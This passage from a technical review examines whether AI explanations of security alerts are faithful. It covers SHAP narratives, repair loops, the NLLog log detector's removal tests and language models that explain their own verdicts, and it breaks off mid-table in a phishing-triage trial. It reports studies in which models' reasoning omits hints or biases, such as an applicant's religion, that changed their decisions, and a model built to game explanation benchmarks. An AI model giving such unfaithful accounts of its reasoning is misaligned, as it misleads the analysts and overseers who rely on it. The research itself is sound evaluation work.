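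The check can also pass an explanation that reverses the direction of a feature's influence. In an example that Sheikhi and colleagues present as high-quality, Phi-4 called a time of zero "small" and described it as "strongly supporting" the attack verdict "due to its negative attribution". A negative attribution means that the value counted against that verdict. The check would not have flagged this mistake, because the word "small" matched the negative sign. The method of Van den Bulck and colleagues would have counted it as a sign error.

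The same explanation also points to a possible problem with the detector that comparing the text with the attributions would not reveal. The two main reasons in the explanation are that the packet arrived 812 seconds after the recording began and that its connection had the identification number 598,269. Capture software normally numbers connections in order, so both values mainly show how late in the recording the packet appeared. The time since the start of the recording was also the most influential feature on average across 100 test records. The detector may therefore have learned when the researchers launched their attacks, which would be useless on a live network.

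Gemma 3 wrote that the high identification number suggested "a high volume of connections". It gave the right value and probably the right sign, but this added interpretation made a doubtful clue sound like evidence of an attack. Without the interpretation, an analyst might have wondered why a high number mattered.

Two security experts also rated how faithful the ExAI5G explanations were, and the four models averaged between 3.3 and 4.1 out of 5. The experts saw the verdict and the explanation but apparently not the attributions, so their ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

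### Finding and repairing errors

A tool can run the comparison with the SHAP table before an analyst sees the narrative, and have a language model correct any errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built such a repair loop:

1. A language model called the narrator writes or revises the narrative.
2. Another, the evaluator, extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature.
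3. A program compares them with the SHAP table and reports, for example, that one feature has the wrong sign.
4. In some versions, a critic adds the correct entry and says what to change.
5. The narrator revises the text, and the loop repeats.

The researchers began with 100 narratives written by DeepSeek-V3, each describing four features behind a prediction about exams, football awards, credit, diabetes or strokes. They chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, and the evaluator found errors in 30 narratives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and no critic, 6 narratives still had errors after one revision and 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%.

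Other models benefited more from a critic. After two revisions, DeepSeek-V3.2 still had 14 faulty narratives without the critic and 5 with it, while Llama 3.3 70B had 23 without it and 13 with it. The prompt already contained the SHAP table, so the models could have looked up the right entries without a critic, but the weaker ones often did not. Most models improved little further when allowed up to nine revisions.

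He and Martens read the remaining faulty narratives to find out what had gone wrong. In some cases the narrator had information that a value was wrong but not what the correct value was. In others it failed to report a surprising attribution correctly. For example, one narrative said that a student's lack of family support had lowered the predicted chance of passing, when it had raised it. Another narrative listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". This rank error remained because the critic instructed the narrator to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else.

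Many of the reported errors were the evaluator's mistakes. For example, it is hard to tell which feature mattered more when a narrative says that one "slightly" helped and another gave a "minor" boost. He and Martens tried to reduce such misreadings by having five language models extract the details and vote. This cut the number of faulty narratives from 3 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but raised it from 5 to 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the critic. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted details more accurately than some of the models that could outvote it.

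Adding an agent to improve the narratives' style undid most of the gains. With this agent and the critic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had 28 faulty narratives after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. The style agent recommended grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, and it sometimes suggested reversing the stated direction of a feature's influence to fit common sense. A tool that edits its explanations for style should therefore check them again afterwards.

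These results depend on an evaluator that both guides the revisions and measures their success. If the evaluator misses an error, the narrator gets no instruction to fix it and the final score doesn't reflect it. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, because an earlier validation of the method had found none. They also count a value as correct if the narrative omits it, so replacing a wrong number with "many" would improve the score.

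The repair loop can still fail, so the tool needs a fallback. Pratama and Tseng recommend a fixed template. For the invented session, it might read: "Upload of 40 GB: raised the score by 0.63. New device: raised it by 0.05. Four failed logins: raised it by 0.02." A program fills in the numbers, so the text cannot reverse a sign or leave out the upload. But in the study by Ziems and colleagues, people who read template sentences did no better than chance on questions about the detector. It therefore makes sense to show the template beside a narrative that passes the checks, and on its own when the narrative fails them.

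A narrative that matches the table perfectly is still only as accurate as the attributions in it. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on the same credit model and found that the two methods' top tens shared eight features but ranked them quite differently. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A narrative could reproduce either order exactly, and checking its wording would not show which order better described the model.

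## NLLog: rewriting logs as sentences before detection

NLLog, a log anomaly detector from June 2026, rewrites log lines as readable sentences before it looks for anomalies. When it raises an alert, the analyst sees the sentences that most influenced the score, each with a signed number. NLLog has no chat layer, so no language model can reverse a sign or misstate a value when explaining these numbers. The numbers could still misrepresent how the sentences affected the detector. The NLLog paper tests for this by deleting sentences and running the detector again, which the HuntGPT, AnomalyExplainer and eX-NIDS papers do not do.

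### From log line to ranked sentence

NLLog processes a session in six steps:

1. Fixed rules replace addresses, numbers and other variable details with placeholders, and a parser groups the lines into templates.
2. A program rewrites each template as a sentence that names the component, its action and the severity level, such as `datanode packet responder: received block <block_id> of size <num> from <ip> (info)`.
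3. MiniLM, a small language model, converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding.
4. NLLog averages the embeddings of all the sentences in the session, with more weight on sentences that are rare in other sessions.
5. A model made of decision trees calculates the probability of an anomaly from this average.
6. TreeSHAP, an exact method for tree models, assigns a SHAP value to each number in the average. A "responsibility matrix" divides these values among the sentences, and the analyst sees up to 15 of them in order of influence.

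The analyst therefore reads the same sentences that went into the detector. But the decision trees use only the average, whose individual numbers have no readable meaning. TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for those numbers, but dividing these values among the sentences is a separate step that needs its own test.

The developers print the four leading sentences for an HDFS session that NLLog correctly flagged:

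| Sentence (shortened) | Occurrences | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Block added to invalid set | 4 | +2.12 |
| Deleting block file | 4 | +1.81 |
| Block map updated | 4 | +1.58 |
| Redundant request to add a stored block (warning) | 1 | +1.14 |

These values are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the anomaly probability. The base value is −14.76. The session's probability was 0.9999998, or about 15.4 in log-odds, so the contributions of all its sentences must add up to about 30.2. The four sentences in the table contribute only 6.65, which added to the base value would give a probability of 0.03%. An analyst who read only those four would see the leading reasons for the alert, but those reasons don't fully account for it.

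### Checking the rewriting

The rewriting program has general rules, extra rules for particular templates, and a fallback that puts the component and severity around the original template. The developers wrote extra rules for 36 of the 44 HDFS templates and for 95 of the 481 templates in BGL, a set of logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. A given template always produces the same sentence, so a person could check all 44 HDFS sentences once, whereas a language model that rewrote every line would need constant checking.

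The developers recommend counting how many templates each kind of rule covers before using NLLog on new logs. They also tested the detector with the fallback alone. On BGL the F1 score barely changed, but on HDFS it fell from 99.82% to 69.50%. They conclude that the extra rules carry much of the useful information for HDFS. But the original HDFS templates had scored 99.76% without any rewriting, so the fallback wording seems to have blurred distinctions already present in them.

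Another comparison suggests that rewriting can lose information. With a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the F1 score on HDFS was 94.33% for the original templates and 84.71% for the rewritten sentences. On BGL, however, rewriting raised the score from 81.64% to 91.86%.

These checks measure coverage and detection, and a detector can detect anomalies accurately from a sentence that misleads a reader. For example, "Added to invalid set" usually describes routine cleanup in Hadoop, where the invalid set is a list of blocks waiting for deletion, but it sounds like data corruption.

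The placeholders remove information too. In the invented session from the start of this report, a 40-gigabyte upload would become an upload of `<num>` bytes, the same as one of 4 kilobytes, so the detector couldn't use the size and the explanation couldn't include it. Averaging also discards the order of events and lets ordinary lines dilute suspicious ones. When the developers padded anomalous HDFS sessions with 50% more normal lines, the share that NLLog detected fell from 100% to 93.5%.

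### How removal tests work

A removal test checks a ranking of sentences against the detector. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the highest-ranked sentence, runs the detector again, then removes the next one as well, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the anomaly probability should fall quickly, and faster than when the researcher deletes random or low-ranked sentences. Here is an invented session with ten sentences:

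| Sentences deleted | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[p(x) - p(x_{-k})\bigr]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability for the full session, $x_{-k}$ is the session without its first $k$ sentences in the chosen order, and $K$ is the number of steps. For the highest-ranked sentences, the drops are 0.36, 0.63 and 0.81, so the AOPC is 0.60. It is 0.11 for the random order and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked sentences. A normalised version divides each drop by the original probability, which raises the 0.60 to 0.67.

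Deletion measures what researchers call comprehensiveness. A sufficiency test instead keeps only the top-ranked sentences and checks whether the probability stays high. An insertion test starts without the sentences and adds them back in order of rank.

### Results on HDFS and BGL

The normalised AOPC averaged 0.552 on BGL and about 1.000 on HDFS, where the anomaly probability fell almost to zero. Inserting the top-ranked sentence raised the probability by 0.029 more than inserting a random one on BGL (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.046), and by 0.072 more on HDFS (0.066 to 0.079). The top-ranked sentences also outperformed the random and lowest-ranked ones throughout the developers' plots. This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the detector.

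The BGL deletion score excludes anomalies that the detector missed. The score divides the drop in probability by the original probability, which is close to zero for these sessions. If a deletion raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.003, the normalised drop would be −2, enough to cancel out two sessions with perfect scores. The detector missed no anomalies on HDFS. The exclusion is reasonable, but the tests also left out normal sessions, so they don't show whether explanations of false alarms are faithful.

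The developers also evaluated detection on AIT-ADS, a collection of security alerts from multi-step attacks, but left removal tests on it to future work. AIT-ADS is the only one of the three datasets that concerns attacks, since HDFS labels mark failures and BGL labels mark system alerts. But NLLog does little rewriting on AIT-ADS, because the "sentences" it produces are tidied alert names.

The higher score on HDFS does not mean its explanations are more faithful than those on BGL. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two simple models whose true attributions are known. Perfect explanations score 0.75 for one and 0.90 for the other, only because the second model relies on fewer features. The paper recommends rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve. Session length probably also affects the scores.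 An average HDFS session has about 19 lines and a BGL session has 100, so deleting the same number of sentences usually removes a much larger share of an HDFS session.

On HDFS, the deletion score is nearly perfect but the insertion gap is small. This could happen if the detector responds to combinations of sentences. Edin and colleagues give an example in which two features have an effect only when both are present, so deleting either one removes the effect of both, while adding one alone has no effect.

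The size of the deletion effect is harder to reconcile with the SHAP values. In the flagged session above, subtracting the top sentence's 2.12 from 15.4 leaves a probability above 99.999%. Yet an average deletion score of about 1.000 means that the probability fell almost to zero at nearly every step in nearly every session. If the deletion test used the same steps as the insertion test, which began with one sentence, deleting a single sentence was usually enough to cause that drop. A SHAP value need not match the effect of a single deletion, as the upload in the invented session showed. An analyst can therefore use NLLog's SHAP values to see which sentences mattered most, but not to work out whether the system would still have raised the alert without one of them.

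The HDFS confidence interval may also be too narrow. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found only 589 distinct combinations of event counts among the 575,061 HDFS sessions. NLLog ignores order and masks the variable details, so it can barely distinguish sessions with the same counts. The 3,368 anomalous test sessions are mostly repeats, so an interval that treats them as independent overstates the evidence.

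The repetition also makes detection look easier than it is. When Xiao and colleagues split HDFS at random, 99.95% of the test sessions matched a combination from the training data. A detector similar to NLLog, with weighted word embeddings and decision trees, had an average precision of 1.000, where 1 means every anomaly ranked above every normal session. Its average precision fell to 0.624 when no combination could appear in both training and test data. NLLog's HDFS and BGL results come from random splits, so its removal tests mostly show how it recognises familiar patterns.

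### Unnatural sessions and inflated scores

Deleting sentences, like deleting words, can create input unlike the training data, and the detector's response may then have little to do with the evidence removed. This is a particular concern for HDFS because almost every session follows a familiar pattern. NLLog's base value corresponds to an anomaly probability of about 0.00004%, so the detector may label a session normal by default once it no longer matches a known anomaly. Comparing the result with that of random deletions controls for part of this effect.

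Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that a deletion causes the change in a model's output, but object that the change may depend on accidents such as the random seed used in training, when people expect it to show what the model learned from the data. They propose also training the model on a copy of each example with most of its words removed, so that shortened texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. NLLog could do the same with shortened sessions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another option, which is to generate realistic replacements for the deleted parts, but this requires a second model that also needs checking.

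A model can score higher on removal tests without giving better explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a component that detects when words are missing from a film review and changes the model's confidence in response. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly highlighted words then scored 0.65.

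Nothing suggests that NLLog's developers did this, but training a detector to pass a removal test raises a similar doubt. In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) deleted the log event with the highest attention weight and checked whether the detector's confidence changed in the expected direction. On BGL, it did in 55% to 82% of cases for four existing detectors and in 89% for their own, FaithLog. But FaithLog's training explicitly rewarded a fall in confidence after this deletion, which partly explains its higher score.

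Different removal tests can also favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four features and a score of 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves 7 points, and keeping only features 3 and 4 preserves 6, so sufficiency favours features 2 and 3. Deleting features 2 and 3 removes 15 points, and deleting features 3 and 4 removes 19, so comprehensiveness favours features 3 and 4.

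Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is meant to show. An analyst who wants to know whether certain lines were needed for the alert should look at a deletion test. If she treats NLLog's short list as the full basis for the alert, a sufficiency test matters more. The results also depend on how the researcher removes or replaces features. For this reason, Akter and colleagues (2026) treat such scores as complementary evidence, not a definitive measure, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

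### What a list of sentences leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful list would leave the analyst to work out what happened. The flagged HDFS session contained four deletions, four updates to the block map and a warning about a redundant request. HDFS normally keeps three copies of each block, so the system may have stored one copy too many and then cleaned up, but NLLog's output does not include this explanation. The count may be the important clue, because the "invalid set" sentence occurred three times in a normal session that the developers also print, and it slightly lowered the score there. An analyst who saw only the wording could not tell why the same sentence raised the score in the flagged session but lowered it in the normal one.

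The highest-ranked sentences may not include the event that made the session anomalous. A BGL session counts as anomalous if at least one of its 100 lines is a labelled alert. In the developers' test, such a line always appeared among NLLog's top 15 sentences but never among the top five, and its median rank was eighth. The results are all multiples of 10%, so the sample may have been as small as ten sessions. The developers say that anomalies appear as groups of related lines. This may well be true, and the ranking could be faithful to a detector that relies on the surrounding lines, but an analyst who read only the top five sentences would have missed the alert.

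LogSemFuse, developed by Jabri and colleagues, goes further by interpreting the pattern. For one HDFS anomaly, it identified invalid block states, cleanup and a failure in the replication pipeline. Participants rated its explanations 4.35 out of 5 for clarity, against 3.07 for explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly. An analyst could act on such a diagnosis more easily than on a list of sentences, but the ratings don't measure whether it was faithful. The evidence for NLLog has the opposite gap, since its developers have yet to test whether the ranked sentences help analysts.

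## Language models that detect the anomaly and explain their own verdict

HuntGPT, AnomalyExplainer and eX-NIDS all separate the detector from the chat layer. A tool can instead use one language model both to decide whether a log record is anomalous and to explain that decision. The model's account of its own decision is called a self-explanation. *RationAnomaly* (2025) describes such a system. Its developers first trained the model on step-by-step diagnoses that experts had checked, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate verdicts and logically consistent reasoning.

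A language model that explains its own verdict can still give an unfaithful explanation, even though no separate chat layer has to guess another model's reasons. The model reaches its verdict through billions of numerical operations, and its explanation is more generated text, which need not report them. If the explanation comes after the verdict, the model may simply write a reason that fits the record and the verdict, much as the eX-NIDS chat layer did. If the reasoning comes first, as a chain of thought, the verdict can depend on it, but also on something in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. Rewarding logical consistency doesn't prevent this, because consistent reasoning can still leave out a factor.

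### Reasons that the models leave out

In an early demonstration of unfaithful explanations, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers to difficult reasoning questions, but that the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

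Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints attributed to a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

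Similar hints could easily occur in a SOC. An analyst might type, "I think this is a false alarm", or the ticket might show that the same model closed a similar alert last week. Either could influence the verdict, yet the model might cite only the log in its explanation.

A keyword search also found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but many answers may simply have been too short to mention the hints, because the prompt asked the models to select one option. Either way, a tool that shows analysts only the final answer could hide a reason that appeared in the model's reasoning.

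The exact rates are uncertain. A different method of judging the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit. Some switches may also have been chance, since language models can answer the same question differently in two runs, and Young ran each version of a question only once per model. A chance switch to the hinted answer would have counted as an influence the model failed to acknowledge.

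Models also omit factors that nobody planted as hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest details that might affect decisions about loans, jobs and university places. They then created pairs of applications that differed in one of these details, and checked whether the detail changed the decisions and whether the reasoning mentioned it.

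Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both had the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. One such pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications, applicants from minority religions were 3.7 percentage points more likely to be approved. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

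Both explanations were grounded, because the debt ratio was in the application, and someone who read only one would have had no reason to doubt it. A log detector could behave similarly. Angdembay's insider-threat scores reflected who the employee was as well as what the employee did. A language model with that tendency might flag a 40-gigabyte upload by a contractor, dismiss the same upload by a manager, and cite the size of the upload both times.

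### Quoting the record in an industrial control study

Making the model quote the log is one way to keep its self-explanation close to the evidence. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o on Modbus, a protocol that power grids use to exchange measurements and commands. The researchers reduced each message to six short tokens: its direction, function code (the type of command), receiving unit, length range, time since the previous message, and error code.

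GPT-4o first labelled each message "normal" or "critical". A second call, with a different prompt, gave it the message and the label and asked it to copy the tokens that supported the label and suggest one token change that would reverse it. The second call could not change the original label, so the evidence was always a justification written afterwards.

Every piece of evidence was an exact copy of text in the message. This 100% score shows only that the explanations were grounded, since a program that picked tokens from the message at random would also score 100%. If GPT-4o had labelled a message critical because of its function code, but the explanation quoted only the message's length, the explanation would be grounded but unfaithful.

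Kong and colleagues therefore ran removal tests like those for NLLog, with these results:

| Change to the message | Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted tokens (sufficiency) | Label stays the same | 95.64% |
| Remove the quoted tokens (necessity) | Label changes | 73.15% |
| Remove them from "critical" messages | Label changes | 95.27% |
| Remove them from "normal" messages | Label changes | 44.19% |
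| Make the suggested change to one token | Label changes | 23.43% |

For critical messages, these results are much better evidence of faithfulness than the exact quotations. The quoted tokens were nearly always needed for the label, and across both labels they were usually enough to reproduce it.

However, the tests lack a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which the NLLog developers included. The comparison matters because the messages are so short. An explanation that quotes three tokens covers half the message, and one that quoted all six would automatically pass the sufficiency test. Removing more tokens also reduced GPT-4o's stated confidence more, by an average of 0.084 for one token and 0.200 for three, but that might have happened with any tokens.

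The explanations of normal verdicts did worse, probably because a message looks normal when nothing in it is alarming. If someone removes a routine function code that the explanation quotes, the other tokens still look routine. The quoted token may have contributed to the verdict without being necessary for it. The quoted evidence is therefore probably less useful to an analyst who wants to know why the system ignored a message.

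The suggested changes failed most often. For example, GPT-4o might suggest replacing function code 129, which signals an error, with 003, an ordinary request to read data. When the researchers made the suggested change, the label reversed in fewer than a quarter of cases, counting suggestions that were impossible to apply as failures. A chatbot that answered "What would have made this normal?" this way would usually be wrong, even though its quotations were exact.

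In 1.13% of critical verdicts, the explanation quoted no token that the researchers considered high-risk. Their system marks these cases for a "silent retry". A retry could correct an omission, but it could also hide a sign that GPT-4o had labelled the message critical without a good reason. In that case, the explanation with no high-risk token might be the faithful one, and retrying until a more alarming token appeared would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

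*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. One objection is that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so removing the words may not be what changed the label. Kong and colleagues reduced this problem by using settings that make GPT-4o's output as repeatable as possible. Running each unchanged message several times would have shown how often the label changed anyway.

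GPT-4o was less accurate than LightGBM, a conventional classifier made of decision trees, on one dataset and more accurate on the other. On the first, its accuracy was 0.982 against LightGBM's 0.999, and it made about 25 times as many errors. On the second, its accuracy was 0.984 against 0.976, and it caught 96% of the critical messages while LightGBM caught 88%. GPT-4o also needed only a prompt with a few examples, not a labelled training set. But LightGBM's verdicts would be easier to explain faithfully, because a tool could calculate its SHAP values exactly and have a chat layer put them into words.

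### Attack explanations compared with the true attack

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a benchmark of system logs from 51 scenarios of attacks and ordinary activity on Linux and Windows machines. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were given the logs in chunks of up to 1,000 lines and had to find attacks and explain what they had found.

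When a model correctly identified an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its explanation with a description of what the attacker had really done. It gave a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for relevant behaviour and file names, and lower scores for contradictions and irrelevant details. The average scores for the four tasks were:

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether activity is an attack | 3.79 |
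| Finding data theft | 4.23 |
| Finding ways the attacker kept access (persistence) | 4.42 |
| Finding movement to other machines (lateral movement) | 4.64 |

These scores measure correctness, not faithfulness. Two of the researchers checked the scoring by rating 30 explanations themselves. Their agreement with each other was 0.409 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's agreement with their consensus was 0.575. On average, Gemini scored the explanations slightly lower than the researchers did, so its scores don't seem to be inflated.

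The scores exclude attacks that a model missed, so a high average can come from very few explanations. GPT-5 scored a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement, but it found only two of the 24 instances in the processed logs.

The scores also leave out the explanations of false alarms, which were common. In the part of the benchmark drawn from a public dataset, GPT-5 identified all five attack scenarios in the first task but also flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of them. An analyst using either model would have read more explanations of harmless activity than of attacks. We don't know whether those explanations of false alarms described the events accurately or sounded less certain, or whether an analyst could have told them apart from explanations of real attacks.

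Anand and colleagues read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 cases the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, and in 17 they cited the sequence of events. For example, GPT-5 flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs" that ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", "whose name implies deletion of security log archives". Both names were in the log and would make many analysts suspicious, but the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. Four of the 19 cases were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation, so some of these alerts may have been reasonable.

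The explanations cite the names, but this doesn't prove that the names caused the false alarms. A direct test would be to rename the file "WeeklyMaintenance.bat" and run the model again. If the model still flags the log, the name was not necessary for the verdict.

A judge could also score the explanations of some false alarms, because the researchers had recorded what they did in five harmless scenarios, such as installing software and browsing the web. Comparing each explanation with that record would separate explanations that describe the events accurately but misjudge them from those that invent an attack. An analyst could correct a misjudgement fairly easily by asking a colleague about the software installation, but an invented event might send her searching for something that never happened.

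### When the model dismisses an attack

A language model that judges alerts also has to justify closing them, and a wrong justification can let an attack continue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common methods of having GPT-4.1 investigate an alert. The model could search the surrounding logs before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst. Each method missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts in a sample of 1,247.

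The models often dismissed attacks after searches that found nothing. With a method that alternates reasoning and searching, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate was almost the same in both cases. This is a correlation, so the empty searches may not have caused all of the dismissed attacks.

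Suppose the model's searches return nothing, and it justifies a dismissal with "I found no related activity". This explanation would be grounded, and it might also be faithful. But the model may have searched for the wrong account or the wrong hour, so an analyst would need to see the searches to judge the explanation.

An analyst might ask the model, "Are you sure?" The study's closest test of this had GPT-4.1 review its own decision in the same conversation. It changed 95 decisions, of which 16 had been wrong and 79 right. In 74 of the 95 cases it retrieved no new records, so it had mostly reinterpreted the same evidence. Its explanation of the same event changed along with the verdict.

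Review worked better in the researchers' own system of proposer, challenger and judge, where the challenger never sees the proposer's private reasoning. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. The whole system missed 3.1% of attacks, but it sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with at most 14.0% for the other methods. Most of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning in one simulated campaign, so the improvement may be smaller for other attacks.

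### Predicting the model's behaviour

Some of the evidence on self-explanations is positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Ziems and colleagues had used the same idea in their decision-tree quiz.

Suppose a language model flags the invented session from the start of this report and explains that a 40-gigabyte upload from a new device is suspicious. An observer then sees the same session, except that the device is familiar, and has to predict the model's verdict. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, it should make the prediction easier.

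In the study, other language models made the predictions. They saw a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question that differed in at most two features. They predicted the answer to the similar question once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

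The denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the NSG was 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Very small models had the lowest scores, but size mattered little among the rest. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest score.

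They also counted "highly misleading" explanations, after which all five predictors gave the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and about 7% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which that principle would have ruled out.

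The rates come from testing each explanation on one similar question, so an explanation that misled the predictors about that question might have helped them with another. Some failures also occurred because the model answered inconsistently, which the predictors could not have foreseen even with a perfect explanation. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved an NSG of 78%, compared with the measured 36%.

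To test whether the benefit comes from the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations. Self-explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

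The outside explanations may have worked so well because large language models learn similar criteria from similar training data. Whatever the cause, a high NSG is weak evidence of introspection, since outside explanations score nearly as well.

NSG is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular explanation is misleading. It can also hide poor results on a whole category of questions. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%. All the main tests used yes-or-no questions about short descriptions with a few features, and none involved logs. A SOC tool could run the test on the alert itself by changing the detail the explanation cites and asking the model for a new verdict.

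People gained much less from explanations than the predictor models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations of general-knowledge questions. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time, because the explanations always came in the second round.

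The explanations helped most when they included a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

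## The Microsoft phishing trial: analysts given false justifications

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which professional security analysts reviewed emails with or without an AI agent. When the agent wrongly called malicious emails harmless and gave a reason, analysts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. The trial measured over-reliance, which means accepting a system's wrong output when a check would have exposed the error. It used emails rather than logs, but the task resembles log triage because the analyst reads a machine's verdict and reason, then decides whether to believe them.

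### How the trial worked

A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to classify each reported email and write a short justification.

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create the errors he wanted to test. For a malicious email, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and borrowed a justification the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the justification written for a real one. He also made sure that no detail in the justification obviously conflicted with the email. He mislabeled ten malicious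 emails this way, and five harmless ones in a similar way.

The agent's justifications for harmless emails are easy to reuse. In the printed sample, the agent writes that the analysis "found no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware" and mentions the branding, the sender's domain and the unsubscribe options. Much of this would also fit a phishing email that carefully imitates a legitimate one.

Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups:

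| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Hidden |
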